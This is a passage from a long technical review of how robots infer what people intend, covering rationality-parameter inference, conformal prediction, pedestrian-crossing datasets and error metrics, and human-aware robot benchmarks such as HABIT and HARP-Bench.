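Its predictions spread out as a result. A robot with β fixed at 5 would also favor neither cup, but it would assign a probability of almost 1 to the person now heading for one of them. It would give only a 1.3% chance that the next two movements go in opposite directions and leave the hand where it is. The robot that infers β gives this a 49% chance, which is a reason for its planner to keep the arm away from the middle of the table too.

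This would not have helped the person who reached for the table beside cup A to keep their balance, because three steady movements towards A raise the robot's belief in β = 5 from 50% to 80%. The robot notices a misreading only if the behaviour looks odd under every goal on its list.

### A drone and a coffee spill

Fisac and colleagues tested the idea with a small quadcopter crossing a room where a person was walking. The robot tracks about ten values of β. Between observations, it moves its belief slightly back towards even odds so that older steps count for less. A model that fits a person well can stop fitting when their behaviour changes, for example when they start pacing while on the phone.

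To plan a flight, the drone runs its model of the person forward one step at a time to estimate the probability that the person will be in each place at each future moment. It then draws a rectangle around each point on a possible path, covering every position of the person that could mean a collision, with a margin for how far the drone might stray from its plan. The planner rejects the point if the chance that the person will be inside the rectangle exceeds 1%. When β falls, the predictions spread to places the drone had ruled out, so it gives the person more room.

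The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone flew across the room. They compared a drone that inferred β with one that fixed β at 10 (very confident) and one that fixed it at 0.05 (hardly confident). When people walked straight to a goal on the drone's list, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill missing from the drone's map, the drone that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner, while the other two came closer to the person. When people visited two goals on the list and then returned to the start, which was not on the list, all three drones kept similar distances, but the one that inferred β was several seconds faster.

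Surprisingly, the least confident drone came closer to people than the one that inferred β, possibly because a low β is not the most cautious assumption. At β = 0, the model assumes that a person chooses a new direction at random at every step. After 25 steps, such a walker is typically only about 5 steps from where they started, whereas someone walking straight to an unlisted door is 25 steps away. A robot that expects aimless movement can therefore underestimate how far a purposeful person will get.

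These results come from replayed recordings of people walking, so nobody could step aside for the drone or be startled by it. The team also flew a real quadcopter around a person, but only as a demonstration.

### What the safety certificate covers

Fisac and colleagues describe their guarantee as a probabilistic safety certificate. Its firmest part is a limit, calculated in advance, on how far the drone can stray from its planned path. This limit holds if the model of the drone's flight is right and disturbances such as wind stay within an assumed range.

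The part about the person is only as reliable as the predictions. The model covers only standing still and walking at about the person's recent speed, so it can't predict that someone will break into a run. Inferring β can spread the predictions over more directions, but it can't add a kind of movement that the model lacks. The robot also received the person's position from a motion-capture system, which few homes have.

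The 1% limit applies to each moment of the flight separately, because calculating the risk of the whole path would take too long. A path with a risk of 0.9% at each of ten moments passes the test, although its total risk could be as high as 9%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic, but argue that the drone replans constantly and so can turn away as the danger becomes clearer. That is reasonable for a drone flying at 0.25 metres per second, but would be less reassuring for a machine that needs a long distance to stop.

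### Pushes that make no sense

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) considers a person who pushes a robot arm away from their body while it carries a cup. If the robot represents height above the table but not distance from people, and the push happens to lower the cup, the robot learns to carry cups lower.

Their remedy is to ask how efficient the push was. Someone who wants the cup lower should push straight down. The robot works out the gentlest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount, compares it with the actual push u, and estimates

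β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of joints the push can act on, seven in this case. If the gentlest push has strength 1 and the person used 1.1, the estimate is about 17. If they pushed with strength 5, mostly sideways, it is 0.15, which suggests that they wanted something else. The robot turns this estimate into a probability that the push concerned a feature it knows. When that probability is close to 1, it changes its weights as usual, and when it is close to 0, it hardly changes them.

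To calibrate the method, the researchers asked 12 people to push the arm once per run to change the cup's height, its angle or its distance from them. They then deleted features from the robot's list and recalculated β for the same pushes. β was significantly higher when the feature a person meant to change was on the list (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to change a missing feature still changed the listed ones noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things people didn't intend to teach it.

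In the main study, 12 participants corrected the arm while it was learning, once with the new method and once with a method that trusted every push. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the arm ended up significantly closer to the desired path with the new method (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not detectably differ. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they didn't feel that the robot understood them or did the task any better. This is what one would expect from a robot that ignores corrections it can't explain, because it avoids learning the wrong thing but still doesn't do what the person wanted.

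### Demonstrations that mislead the detector

In 2020, Bobu and colleagues extended the method to full demonstrations, in which 12 people guided the arm as it carried a cup. The robot evaluated 19 combinations of weights on its three features and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, which the robot had a feature for, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave it high confidence in the right weights. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which it had no feature for, its confidence was low for every combination.

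The detector failed in two further cases. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot concluded with high confidence that these people cared about the laptop, so it missed the gap in its list. It made the opposite error when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The robot defined the best path as one that drops to table height immediately and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked poorly explained even though the robot had the right feature. The robot could identify the feature from all 12 demonstrations together.

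The robot also can't tell from low confidence what is wrong. Bobu and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people choose. Even if a feature is missing, one push is consistent with a huge number of candidate features, so the person still has to teach the robot the right one. With a longer list of features, the robot also needs many varied examples to show that no single hypothesis explains them all.

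### When people choose to step in

These methods ignore when the person decides to make a correction. If a robot arm is drifting towards the blue hole and the person wants the red one, they may wait to step in until the movement can no longer be a roundabout way to red. The timing is therefore evidence of which goal the robot had just begun to miss.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested whether the timing of corrections helps a robot infer a person's goal. They used recordings of 120 participants supervising a robot arm that put blocks into coloured holes. The data include 3,585 corrections. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would earn them a bonus, but it was following prepared paths, some of them deliberately wrong. A neural network learned to predict when people would intervene, given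 the robot's path and a possible goal. Applying Bayes' rule to these predictions raised the probability of goals under which an intervention at that moment was likely.

Timing helped when the robot had seen only the start of a correction and the correction began in the first 90% of the path. Combining timing with where the person grabbed the arm and which way they first moved it then gave a better estimate of the goal than timing alone or position and direction alone. When the researchers included corrections that began later, adding timing made the estimate worse than using position and direction alone. Many people waited until the arm was nearly at the board, where the position of their hand already indicated the hole. Timing also added nothing if the robot knew where the person let go, since that was usually right beside the goal.

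The method could let a robot start helping partway through a correction, but Wang and colleagues analysed the recordings afterwards and have not yet run it on a working robot. Their earlier study with the same participants found that people tend to step in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seems more competent. The same delay could therefore mean different things depending on how competent the person thinks the robot is.

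### Drawing the goal out

A robot can try to prompt a person to reveal their goal instead of waiting for them to do so. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* describes a robot that looks for "critical decision points", situations in which different goals call for different next actions. The robot scores a situation by adding up the differences in action probabilities between every pair of goals. If salad and stew both need the same vegetables, fetching them doesn't reveal which dish the person is making. Once all the vegetables are on the counter, the person has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, which reveals the dish.

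The robot in this example fetches the remaining ingredients. This is useful for both dishes and leaves the person with the actions that show which dish they have in mind. The robot is trying to find out what the person wants, unlike the robots that steered their partners towards a higher reward.

In simulations with 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average, the robot and its partner needed 0.7 extra steps. They needed 7 extra steps when the robot only tried to gain as much information as possible at each stage, because it committed to ingredients that weren't in the recipe, and 11 when it updated its beliefs without trying to influence the person. The researchers also ran a game of hide-and-seek, in which the seeking robot showed itself to make the hider move, then moved out of sight and watched where the hider went. With real robots, the seeker caught the hider in 27 steps on average,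 24 fewer than a robot that only chased.

However, a researcher played the human in all the physical trials, in both the kitchen and the game. The robot also had a complete list of goals and assumed that the person made no mistakes. If the person is making soup for the freezer and soup isn't on the list, a robot using the same method will steer them towards a meaningless choice and then draw a conclusion from it.

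### Goals that nobody listed

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, infer a person's goal without a fixed list of possible goals. A person says something vague, such as "I want a quick Italian dinner", and starts cooking. A language model proposes dishes that fit both the words and the actions so far, and adds and drops candidates as the person continues.

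The robot can also ask a question, but only when its uncertainty is worth an interruption. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p(g) log p(g), and asks if

H / log(n) > C,

where n is the number of candidate dishes and C is the cost of interrupting. C jumps after each question and then declines, which stops the robot from pestering. With four equally likely dishes the left side is 1, the highest it can be. With one dish at 91% and three at 3% it is 0.29, so the robot asks only if interrupting is cheap.

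In 967 simulated sessions, robots that used only language or only actions made 11 to 14 mistakes per meal. The combined method made 4.9 without questions and 4.1 with them, or 3.1 with a larger language model. It asked roughly two questions per meal. Questions improved the robot's guesses more than its behaviour, raising the accuracy of its top guess from 58% to 75%. However, the simulated cooks never made an error, and the only tests with people were three trials with members of the research group. The real robot needed 12 to 14 seconds to choose each action.

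The robot asks only when it is unsure which of the candidate dishes to choose. The language model makes it less likely that the right dish is missing from the candidates, but the rule for asking does not detect when it is.

### Sets with a guaranteed error rate

With conformal prediction, a robot outputs a set of possible intentions rather than a single guess. The set is guaranteed to contain the person's true intention at least, say, 90% of the time, even when the robot's probabilities are wrong. The method requires past cases in which somebody recorded what the person wanted.

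Suppose there are 99 such cases. For each one, the robot's score is 1 minus the probability it gave the true intention, so a high score means a bad guess. The robot takes the 90th smallest score as its limit. If the limit is 0.85, then in a new case the robot keeps every intention it considers at least 15% likely. If it gives cup A 70%, cup B 20% and everything else less than 15%, it keeps A and B. The robot can act when it keeps only one intention, and ask or wait when it keeps more.

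If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true intention. This holds even if the robot's model of people is poor, but a poor model produces large sets.

The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the old ones, and robots tend to break this condition. People who have worked with a robot for a month behave differently from those in the calibration data, partly because of what the robot did. The 90% is also an average, so the guarantee still holds if the set is right 95% of the time for nine users out of ten and 45% of the time for the tenth, who has a tremor. It covers one decision at a time, so a meal with twenty decisions will probably include a miss unless the designers calibrate on whole meals.

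An incomplete list is a problem here too, because a set drawn from a list of cups cannot include "steadying themselves". If the calibration cases include people who wanted something unlisted, each of them counts as a miss whatever the limit, and if they make up more than 10% of cases, no limit can achieve the promised rate. If the researchers left such people out, the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

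### False alarms and missed dangers

So far a wrong guess has cost a few seconds or a spoiled dish. Consider a caregiving robot that watches a person with dementia in the kitchen and can take hold of their arm if they seem about to touch a hot pan. They may also be reaching for the knob to turn the hob off. If p is the probability of danger, the robot should intervene when

p × (harm of a missed danger) > (1 − p) × (harm of a false alarm).

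If a burn is 50 times as bad as a needless grab, this means intervening whenever p is above 1/51, or about 2%.

Suppose that one reach in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the robot flags 95% of the dangerous reaches and 5% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 reaches, it will flag about 10 dangerous ones and 500 harmless ones. Only 1.9% of flagged reaches are dangerous, so the robot should leave the person alone. If a burn is 100 times as bad as a needless grab, the threshold for grabbing falls to 1% and the robot should grab, even though 98% of its grabs will be needless.

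Both answers follow from the same detector, so we can't decide from accuracy figures alone whether a robot should step in. The harm of a false alarm is also easy to underestimate. A grab can unbalance someone, and a person whose arm is seized fifty times for every burn prevented may stop cooking or have the robot removed. Choosing a less harmful response does more to justify stepping in than a slightly better detector would. Saying "careful, that's hot" or switching off the hob does so little harm when it is unnecessary that the robot can do it on weak evidence.

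Low model confidence is hard for a caregiving robot to act on. A person who is falling moves in a way that fits none of the goals in the robot's model, so an unexplained movement may itself be the emergency. Ignoring an unexplained push is a sensible default for a robot learning preferences, but it could be dangerous in caregiving. Stopping can also be unsafe if the robot is supporting the person's weight.

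### The cost of caution

A robot can also be so uncertain that it does nothing. The drone flies in a room 3.66 metres square and has to keep the person out of a square at least 0.3 metres wide around itself. If it assigned equal probability to every position in the room, the chance of the person being in that square would be 0.7%, which is within the limit. When the margin for flight error widens the square to 0.4 metres, the chance rises to 1.2%, which exceeds the limit at every point in the room, including where the drone is hovering.

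Fisac and colleagues call this the trade-off between safety and liveness, and they leave the robot's designers or operators to decide how much risk is acceptable. Inferring β eases the trade-off because the robot is cautious only while its model is failing. Their drone could therefore be both safer and faster around the spill, and it did no worse when people walked straight to a known goal. But each of those walks included at most one staged surprise. In a kitchen with two children and a dog, much of what happens would not match any goal on the robot's list, and a robot that backed away each time would rarely finish a task such as carrying a cup to the table.

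## Tests on recorded human movement

Laboratory trials are small because researchers have to stage every encounter, and 16 people walking around a room show little of how people behave on a street. Dashboard cameras record many people going about their day, so researchers can use the footage to test a predictor on much more varied behaviour.

The procedure is similar for any kind of movement. Researchers cut each recording into short windows and give the predictor the first part of each, such as half a second of video. The predictor forecasts what comes next, and they compare its forecast with what the person did. They train the predictor on some people and test it on others. Much of this work concerns pedestrians, because a car needs time to brake before someone steps in front of it.

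### Wanting to cross and crossing

*TrajFusionNet* (2025) calls JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving) and PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) the most popular datasets for predicting whether pedestrians will cross. JAAD has 346 video clips from North America and Europe, with a box around each pedestrian and tags for what some of them are doing. A widely used subset is mostly people who are crossing or about to cross, and the full set adds 2,100 people who are away from the road. PIE has over six hours of footage of daytime driving in Toronto. It includes the car's speed and labels for actions such as walking, looking and crossing for 1,842 pedestrians.

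*PIE* also labels what each pedestrian wanted. Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) could not interview people on the street, so they showed short clips to viewers and asked, "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" Five people in a laboratory rated every clip on a five-point scale, and online viewers gave ten more ratings per clip.

York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* page lists 519 people who wanted to cross and did, 894 who wanted to and did not, and 429 who did not want to. A car that predicted that everyone who wanted to cross would step in front of it would be wrong about 63% of them. Most of those who wanted to cross but did not were probably waiting for a gap or a green light.

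The viewers' ratings were consistent, with a reliability of 0.97 in the laboratory and 0.93 online, where 1 is perfect. These figures are for ratings averaged over five or ten viewers. The standard conversion to a single viewer gives about 0.87 and 0.57, so one online viewer's rating is much less dependable than the average. Agreement also does not show that the ratings were correct, because nobody checked them with the pedestrians.

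Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024), in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, point out that most papers on "intention prediction" actually predict whether pedestrians will cross. They also reject JAAD's intention labels, because its annotators assumed that everyone wanted to cross except bystanders and people they considered irrelevant. In their view, traffic affects whether people act on an intention but has little effect on the intention itself. *PSI* (2021), which describes another set of street videos, gives some reason to doubt this. Its annotators thought some pedestrians' intentions changed as they interacted with drivers, although the annotators disagreed about when.

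Predictions about the same person can also fluctuate. The best of four models that Rasouli and Kotseruba tested on PIE predicted crossing with 91% accuracy, averaged over pedestrians, but every prediction was correct for only 80% of pedestrians. A car that acted on such predictions might brake, accelerate and brake again for a pedestrian whose behavior had not changed.

### Average errors and rare mistakes

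Some predictors forecast a path instead of answering yes or no. If p_t is the person's recorded position at step t, p̂_t is the predicted position and there are T steps, the two usual scores are

average displacement error (ADE) = (1/T) Σ ‖p̂_t − p_t‖,

final displacement error (FDE) = ‖p̂_T − p_T‖.

Average displacement error is the average distance between a person's predicted and actual positions over the whole path, and final displacement error is the distance at the end of the path. Researchers then average both scores over everyone in the test.

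Suppose two predictors forecast the positions of 100 pedestrians at a kerb after one, two and three seconds. Predictor A is slightly wrong about all of them. Predictor B is slightly more accurate for 99, but it forecasts that the last person will stand still, and that person walks into the road at 1.1 metres per second.

| | Errors after 1, 2 and 3 seconds | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, all 100 people | 0.11, 0.22, 0.33 m | 0.22 m | 0.33 m |
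| B, 99 people | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 m | 0.20 m | 0.30 m |
| B, the last person | 1.10, 2.20, 3.30 m | 2.20 m | 3.30 m |
| B, average | | 0.22 m | 0.33 m |

The two predictors have identical scores, but a car using B might keep driving towards a person in the road. A count of errors above one metre would distinguish them, since A has none and B has one.

*Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* (Avineri, Gil and Aperstein, 2026) reports such counts for drone recordings of one junction in Aachen, Germany. The network receives 1.6 seconds of movement and predicts the next 2.4 seconds. The researchers first changed its training so that errors above one metre in either direction counted 20% more.

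They then added whether the pedestrian was in a crossing area, and the time to collision, which is how long it would take a vehicle and a pedestrian to collide if both kept their current speed and direction. If a car is moving at 10 metres per second towards a person standing 20 metres ahead, the time to collision is two seconds.

| Network | ADE | FDE | Windows with ADE above 1 m | Windows with FDE above 1 m |
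|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions only, ordinary training | 0.210 m | 0.550 m | 247 | 7,521 |
| Positions only, large errors count more | 0.190 m | 0.503 m | 161 | 6,033 |
| The same training, with crossing areas and time to collision | 0.184 m | 0.491 m | 107 | 5,655 |

The last network's average error was 12% lower than the first's, and it had 57% fewer windows with an average error above one metre. It still misplaced almost one person in ten by more than a metre at the end of the prediction. The extra information helped only when a separate part of the network summarised it first. When the researchers fed it directly into the ordinary network, the average error rose to 1.562 metres.

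The counts come from 59,095 test windows, but a new window starts every 0.2 seconds, so one person can supply dozens. The researchers kept about a fifth of the junction's 2,099 pedestrians for testing, so the windows come from at most about 420 people, and the 107 worst windows could come from just a few of them.

The score also does not depend on time to collision, which is only an input to the network, so a large error in front of a moving car counts the same as one on an empty street. Avineri and colleagues do not claim that their method would reduce crashes, and they describe the one-metre limit as a practical choice.

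### Pedestrians at night

*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 78 street-scene datasets and found that uneven coverage was a recurring problem. For example, PIE has no night footage and JAAD has three night clips. For *NightSteps* (2026), Takken and You filmed for an hour from a car in central Amsterdam on a May night and added YouTube videos of night drives in New York, Buenos Aires, Hong Kong, Tokyo and Madrid.

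Detection software drew a box around each pedestrian and followed them from frame to frame. It sometimes lost people in the dark and treated them as new people when they reappeared, which left fewer usable examples. One person then labelled 244 pedestrians by hand, 61 of whom crossed. Takken and You acknowledge that relying on one person makes labelling errors more likely.

The test used two-second clips of 115 pedestrians. If a pedestrian crossed, the clip ended just as the crossing began. Five people with driving licences and two general-purpose AI models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT 5.5, had to predict whether each pedestrian would cross.

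| | Correct answers | Share of actual crossings predicted | Share of predicted crossings that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 60% | 53% | 35% |
| ChatGPT | 79% | 66% | 62% |
| Five people, on average | 88% | 86% | 76% |
| Always answering "no" | 72% | 0% | none predicted |

Only 32 of the 115 pedestrians crossed, so a program that always answered "no" would have been more accurate than Gemini and nearly as accurate as ChatGPT. But it would have missed all 32 crossings, while Gemini missed 15 and ChatGPT missed 11.

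These results don't show how well specialised crossing predictors work at night, because Takken and You didn't test any. Both general models also have newer versions. There were no daytime clips for comparison, so darkness may not explain all the errors. The clips of people who crossed ended as they set off, so a correct answer would have given a car very little warning.

The individual failures are more informative than the averages. In Amsterdam, Gemini wrongly predicted that someone in a dimly lit group would cross. In New York, a lamppost briefly hid a poorly lit pedestrian, and the detection software lost track of them. Gemini predicted that this person would not cross, but all five human assessors correctly predicted that they would. In Hong Kong, the car was moving fast and the software was late to detect a person at the roadside. ChatGPT wrongly predicted that the person would cross,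 while Gemini and all the human assessors were right.

In Buenos Aires, a pedestrian came out quickly from behind a large object, headed for the road and stopped at the last moment. Both models correctly predicted that the pedestrian would not cross, but all five human assessors predicted a crossing. For a driver, wrongly expecting someone to cross is the safer mistake, because it usually leads only to some unnecessary braking.

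Everyone was wrong about a person in Madrid who was standing still at the side of the road, waiting for a traffic light that the footage did not show. The light turned green and the person crossed. Closer attention to the person's posture would probably not have helped, because someone waiting for a green light can look just like someone waiting for a friend.

In *Traffic-Aware Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, Orvati Nia and Lin (2025) gave a network the colour of the traffic lights and the size of the box around each pedestrian. Its accuracy on PIE was 4.75% higher than the baseline's. They took the colours from PIE's hand-made labels, so a car that had to recognise the lights itself might gain less, and it would gain nothing from lights its cameras could not see.

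### A standing person who seems to walk

Lampposts and parked vans hide people in daylight too. In *Occlusion-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reconstruct the hidden part of a pedestrian's movement before predicting whether the person would cross the road. When the researchers removed five scattered frames out of 15, the model was right 90% of the time on the PIE dataset, compared with 85% for the best earlier method.

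But five frames last only a sixth of a second, and the researchers removed them at random. A parked van can hide someone for much longer, often where they are about to step into the road.

The model also made a mistake unrelated to hidden frames when the car approached a pedestrian standing still at a corner. The car's movement made the person appear to drift past the kerb and the buildings behind them. The box around the person grew and shifted slightly, much as it would if they had started walking, and the model predicted that they would cross. The model received the car's speed as input, but it had no information about the kerb and did not correct the image for the car's movement. In a second failure, a pedestrian suddenly stepped forward as the car approached, and the model wrongly inferred that they intended to cross.

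Another of the study's results suggests a less visible problem. The model predicted 79% of cases correctly when its only input was the car's speed. That is high for a model with no information about the pedestrian. Liu and colleagues instead conclude that speed is only weakly related to crossing, because this was the lowest score of any combination of inputs.

This is probably because human drivers stop at red lights and slow down for people who are about to cross, so the car's speed is a clue to what the pedestrian will do. In Rasouli and Kotseruba's test data from PIE, the pedestrian crossed in 79% of the samples where the car was stationary, but in only 4% of those where it was travelling faster than 30 km/h.

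This imbalance also helps explain why the best model's average precision in the study fell from 0.95 when the car was stationary to 0.16 above 30 km/h. Average precision is roughly the share of predicted crossings that are real, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds for predicting one. The score for random guessing would also have fallen, from about 0.79 to 0.04, because crossings were much rarer at higher speeds. The model therefore still did well above chance, but most of its warnings above 30 km/h would be false. The 0.16 score is also based on only 25 samples of people crossing.

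### Why a good score may not carry over

Suppose a predictor trained on these recordings controls a car. In the recordings, a human driver noticed the pedestrian and slowed down, so the predictor learned that people tend to cross in front of slowing cars. The robot car has no human driver to slow it down, and if it is still moving fast, the predictor may forecast that the pedestrian will wait, which makes the car less likely to brake.

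This would be causal confusion, and a test on recordings would not expose it because human drivers do the braking in the test clips too. None of these studies put a predictor in control of a car, so we don't know how often it would happen.

Pedestrians react to cars, which would be a problem even for a predictor that ignored the car's speed. Suppose that in one recording the driver keeps going and the pedestrian waits. A more cautious robot car would have braked. Researchers can replay the recording with a simulated car that brakes, but the recorded pedestrian will still wait. A real pedestrian might see the car slow down and start to cross, so a prediction of waiting that is correct in the test could be wrong on the road.

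The replayed walks in the drone study had the same limitation, and so do robot policies trained on recorded teamwork. People respond to the robot's behaviour in ways that the recordings do not contain, which creates a distribution shift. Failures on recordings can still be useful warnings, because a model that mistakes a standing person for a walking one in a video is likely to make the same mistake in traffic.

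### Predicting the response to a plan

One way to account for people's reactions is to give the predictor the robot's planned action. *INTERACT* (Kedia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person and a robot arm both reaching for objects on a shelf. An ordinary predictor may assign equal probability to the person taking either object, so the robot treats both as unsafe to reach for. If the predictor also receives the robot's plan to take the can on the right, it can predict that the person will take the pepper.

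An ordinary predictor learns P(z | φ), where φ is a person's movement over the last second and z is their movement over the next second. InteRACT learns P(z | φ, a), where a is the place the robot's hand is about to reach. Kedia and colleagues call z the person's intent, although it is a sequence of upper-body positions rather than a goal.

Recordings of people working with robots are scarce, so they trained the model in three stages:

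1. It learned general human movement, mostly from a large collection of recordings of single people, which the researchers combined into artificial pairs.
2. It learned from 270 episodes in which two people set a table, handed over objects or cooked together. One person's future position took the place of the robot's plan.
3. It adapted to robots using 217 episodes in which a person worked beside a robot arm, while a second person steered the arm with their own hand.

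In the third stage, the researchers recorded the operator's body as well as the arm, so every position of the arm had a matching human position. They trained the network to give the two positions similar embeddings, which helped it apply what it had learned from pairs of people.

In all three human-robot tasks, the model had a lower final displacement error than predictors that did not use the robot's plan. Matching the embeddings reduced the error further. A model trained only on the human-robot episodes did much worse, so training on the recordings of people helped.

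These scores still come from recorded episodes, and Kedia and colleagues leave live planning to future work. The operator's behaviour could also create a misleading pattern in the data. If the operator always waited to see which object the person wanted and then reached for the other one, the model could learn that the person always takes whichever object the robot leaves. A robot that relied on this model might reach for the object the person wanted, because the model would predict that the person would switch to the other one.

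The model needs to learn how the robot affects the person, but the recordings also contain the person's effect on the robot. Researchers could separate the two effects by choosing some of the robot's movements at random and recording how people respond. This is feasible with a slow arm and two objects on a shelf, but would be too dangerous with a fast car and a pedestrian.

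## Tests of pretrained models that read people and instructions

A pedestrian predictor produces a forecast that researchers can compare with what the person did. Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into the robot's next few movements and produce no forecast of the person. Developers train these models on a very large collection of recordings, images and text, then adapt them to a particular robot and task with a few hundred demonstrations.

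The adaptation is a form of imitation learning. If a person in the demonstrations reaches across the table and the operator pulls the robot's arm back, the network becomes more likely to output the same retreat when it receives similar images. It doesn't need a list of possible goals, so it avoids the errors that occur when such a list omits the person's actual goal. But anything the network has inferred about the person exists only as unlabelled numbers inside it, so a designer can't look up which cup the robot expects the person to take. There is also no β whose fall would indicate that the robot's model of the person fits badly. Researchers have to stage situations and count what goes wrong to find out how such a robot interprets people.

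### Three roles and their typical failures

Most collections of robot demonstrations show a robot working alone, so they contain no examples of how to behave around people. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *HABIT*, published 10,563 demonstrations in June 2026 in which a person shares a table with a two-armed robot that a second person controls remotely. They divide the tasks by the first person's role, and each role has a typical failure:

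| Person's role | Example | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborator, who does part of a joint task | The person lifts objects off a shelf so that the robot can dust it | The robot starts before the person has finished |
| Coworker, who does separate work in the same space | Both sort rubbish from one table into bins | The robot hits the person |
| Supervisor, who directs the robot | The person points at a container and the robot puts bread in it | The robot chooses the wrong container |

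The researchers adapted two pretrained models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6. For each coworker and supervisor task, they trained one version on about 200 demonstrations with a person present and another on about 200 without. They didn't train a second version for the collaborator tasks because a robot can't do those alone. They then tested each version with a person in 20 trials per task. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed every step at the right time and never touched the person or anything they were holding.

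Both models did better after training with a person present, mainly because they collided less in the coworker tasks. In one supervisor task, serving a donut, the two kinds of training worked about equally well because the spoken instruction already specified which donut. The results for the versions trained with a person present, from June 2026, were:

| Task | π0.5, successful trials | π0.5, response to the person | GR00T N1.6, response to the person |
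|---|---|---|---|
| Dusting a shelf (collaborator) | 45% | 2.5 s after the person finished | 4.4 s |
| Lifting dishes for a napkin (collaborator) | 95% | 4.6 s | 7.6 s |
| Sorting rubbish (coworker) | 65% | Retreated in 100% of 43 conflicts | 89% of 47 |
| Packing boxes (coworker) | 85% | Retreated in 100% of 49 conflicts | 95% of 63 |
| Storing bread (supervisor) | 70% | 3.0 s after the gesture began | 6.4 s |
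| Serving a donut (supervisor) | 95% | 7.1 s | 9.9 s |

A conflict here means the person's arm entered the space where the robot was working. GR00T N1.6 failed to retreat in about 8 of 110 conflicts, and π0.5 retreated in all 92. If the conflicts were independent, π0.5's result is still compatible with a true collision rate of about 3%. The box-packing task averaged three conflicts per trial, so a robot with that rate would hit someone about once every 11 trials.

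The success rates are also imprecise. With 20 trials, a measured rate of 65% is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%. The large improvements in the coworker tasks are therefore more convincing than small differences between the other tasks.

### What the robot learned to wait for

In early recordings for the supervisor tasks, the person pointed immediately after the instruction, and the trained robot began moving before the gesture. Because the two came so close together, the network could have learned to start on the instruction, which would be a case of causal confusion. Song and colleagues then had the person wait a random time, up to 30 seconds, before pointing. The robot trained on the new recordings waited for the gesture even when it came four minutes late.

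The robot's behaviour around coworkers also depended on how the operators responded to people in the demonstrations. At first, the operators stopped the robot's arm when a person approached, and the trained robot often collided with people, perhaps because a stationary arm is still in the way. When the operators pulled the arm back instead, the robot learned to avoid the person. Song and colleagues conclude that operators have to demonstrate the right behaviour consistently, not just record a person in the scene.

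It is less clear that the robot understands pointing. In the bread task, the instruction gave the container's number, and the person pointed at the same container. A robot that identified the container from the words and used the gesture only as a signal to start would have passed the test. The gesture did work as a starting signal, because the robot never started when nobody was there to point, even though the instruction told it where to put the bread. Song and colleagues attribute the improvement on this task to the information the gesture gave about the target. They could test this by leaving the number out of the instruction, or by having the person point at a container other than the one named.

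Adding the demonstrations without a person to the training data fixed the robot's failure to start. π0.5 then had its highest success rates on both tasks, with and without a person present.

The main trials all used the same person, whom the robot had seen in training. π0.5's average success over the six tasks fell from 76% to 65% when this person wore new colours, and to 64% with people of different builds. Most of the additional failures came from handling objects badly, but the robot also followed pointing gestures less reliably when the person's build was unfamiliar. Song and colleagues also had two people take turns at the rubbish table, although the training data never showed more than one person. The robot avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts, and both collisions happened when the two people moved at once.

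### What knowing about the person is worth

A robot can fail a task because it misreads the person or because it drops a bowl, and a success rate doesn't distinguish the two. *HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes with simulated tasks around an animated person, who may show the robot what to do, complete part of the job, pick up something the robot needs or work nearby.

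The researchers wrote two expert programs that knew the exact position of every object and used the same grasping and planning methods. Only one also received information about what the person was doing. In the November 2026 results, that program succeeded in 99% of episodes and the other in 48%. The gap of 51 percentage points is an estimate of how much a robot that handles objects well gains from knowing what the person is doing.

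π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) had the highest success rate of the four learned networks, but it succeeded in only 19% of episodes. The low rate is weak evidence about how well π0 reads people, because the networks failed mainly at handling objects and recovering from their own mistakes. ACT, an imitation network without π0's large-scale pretraining, succeeded in 10% of episodes, but it collided in the fewest episodes (also 10%) and kept the greatest distance from the person. A useful test has to measure success and safety together, because a robot that barely moves will rarely hit anyone.

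Zhou and colleagues also tested one family of tasks on a real robot. Training on the simulated demonstrations helped when a person did part of the job, but not when a person interrupted the robot. This may be partly because the animated people followed a script, whereas a real person who interrupts a robot also reacts to what it does next.

### When a remark becomes a command

In many commercial robots, a large language model, often running on a remote server, selects an action. A translation layer matches the action to one of the robot's built-in skills, such as turning left or waving, and smaller models and control programs turn the skill into motor commands. This design produces a written record of how the robot interpreted the person, but the robot may not act on that interpretation.

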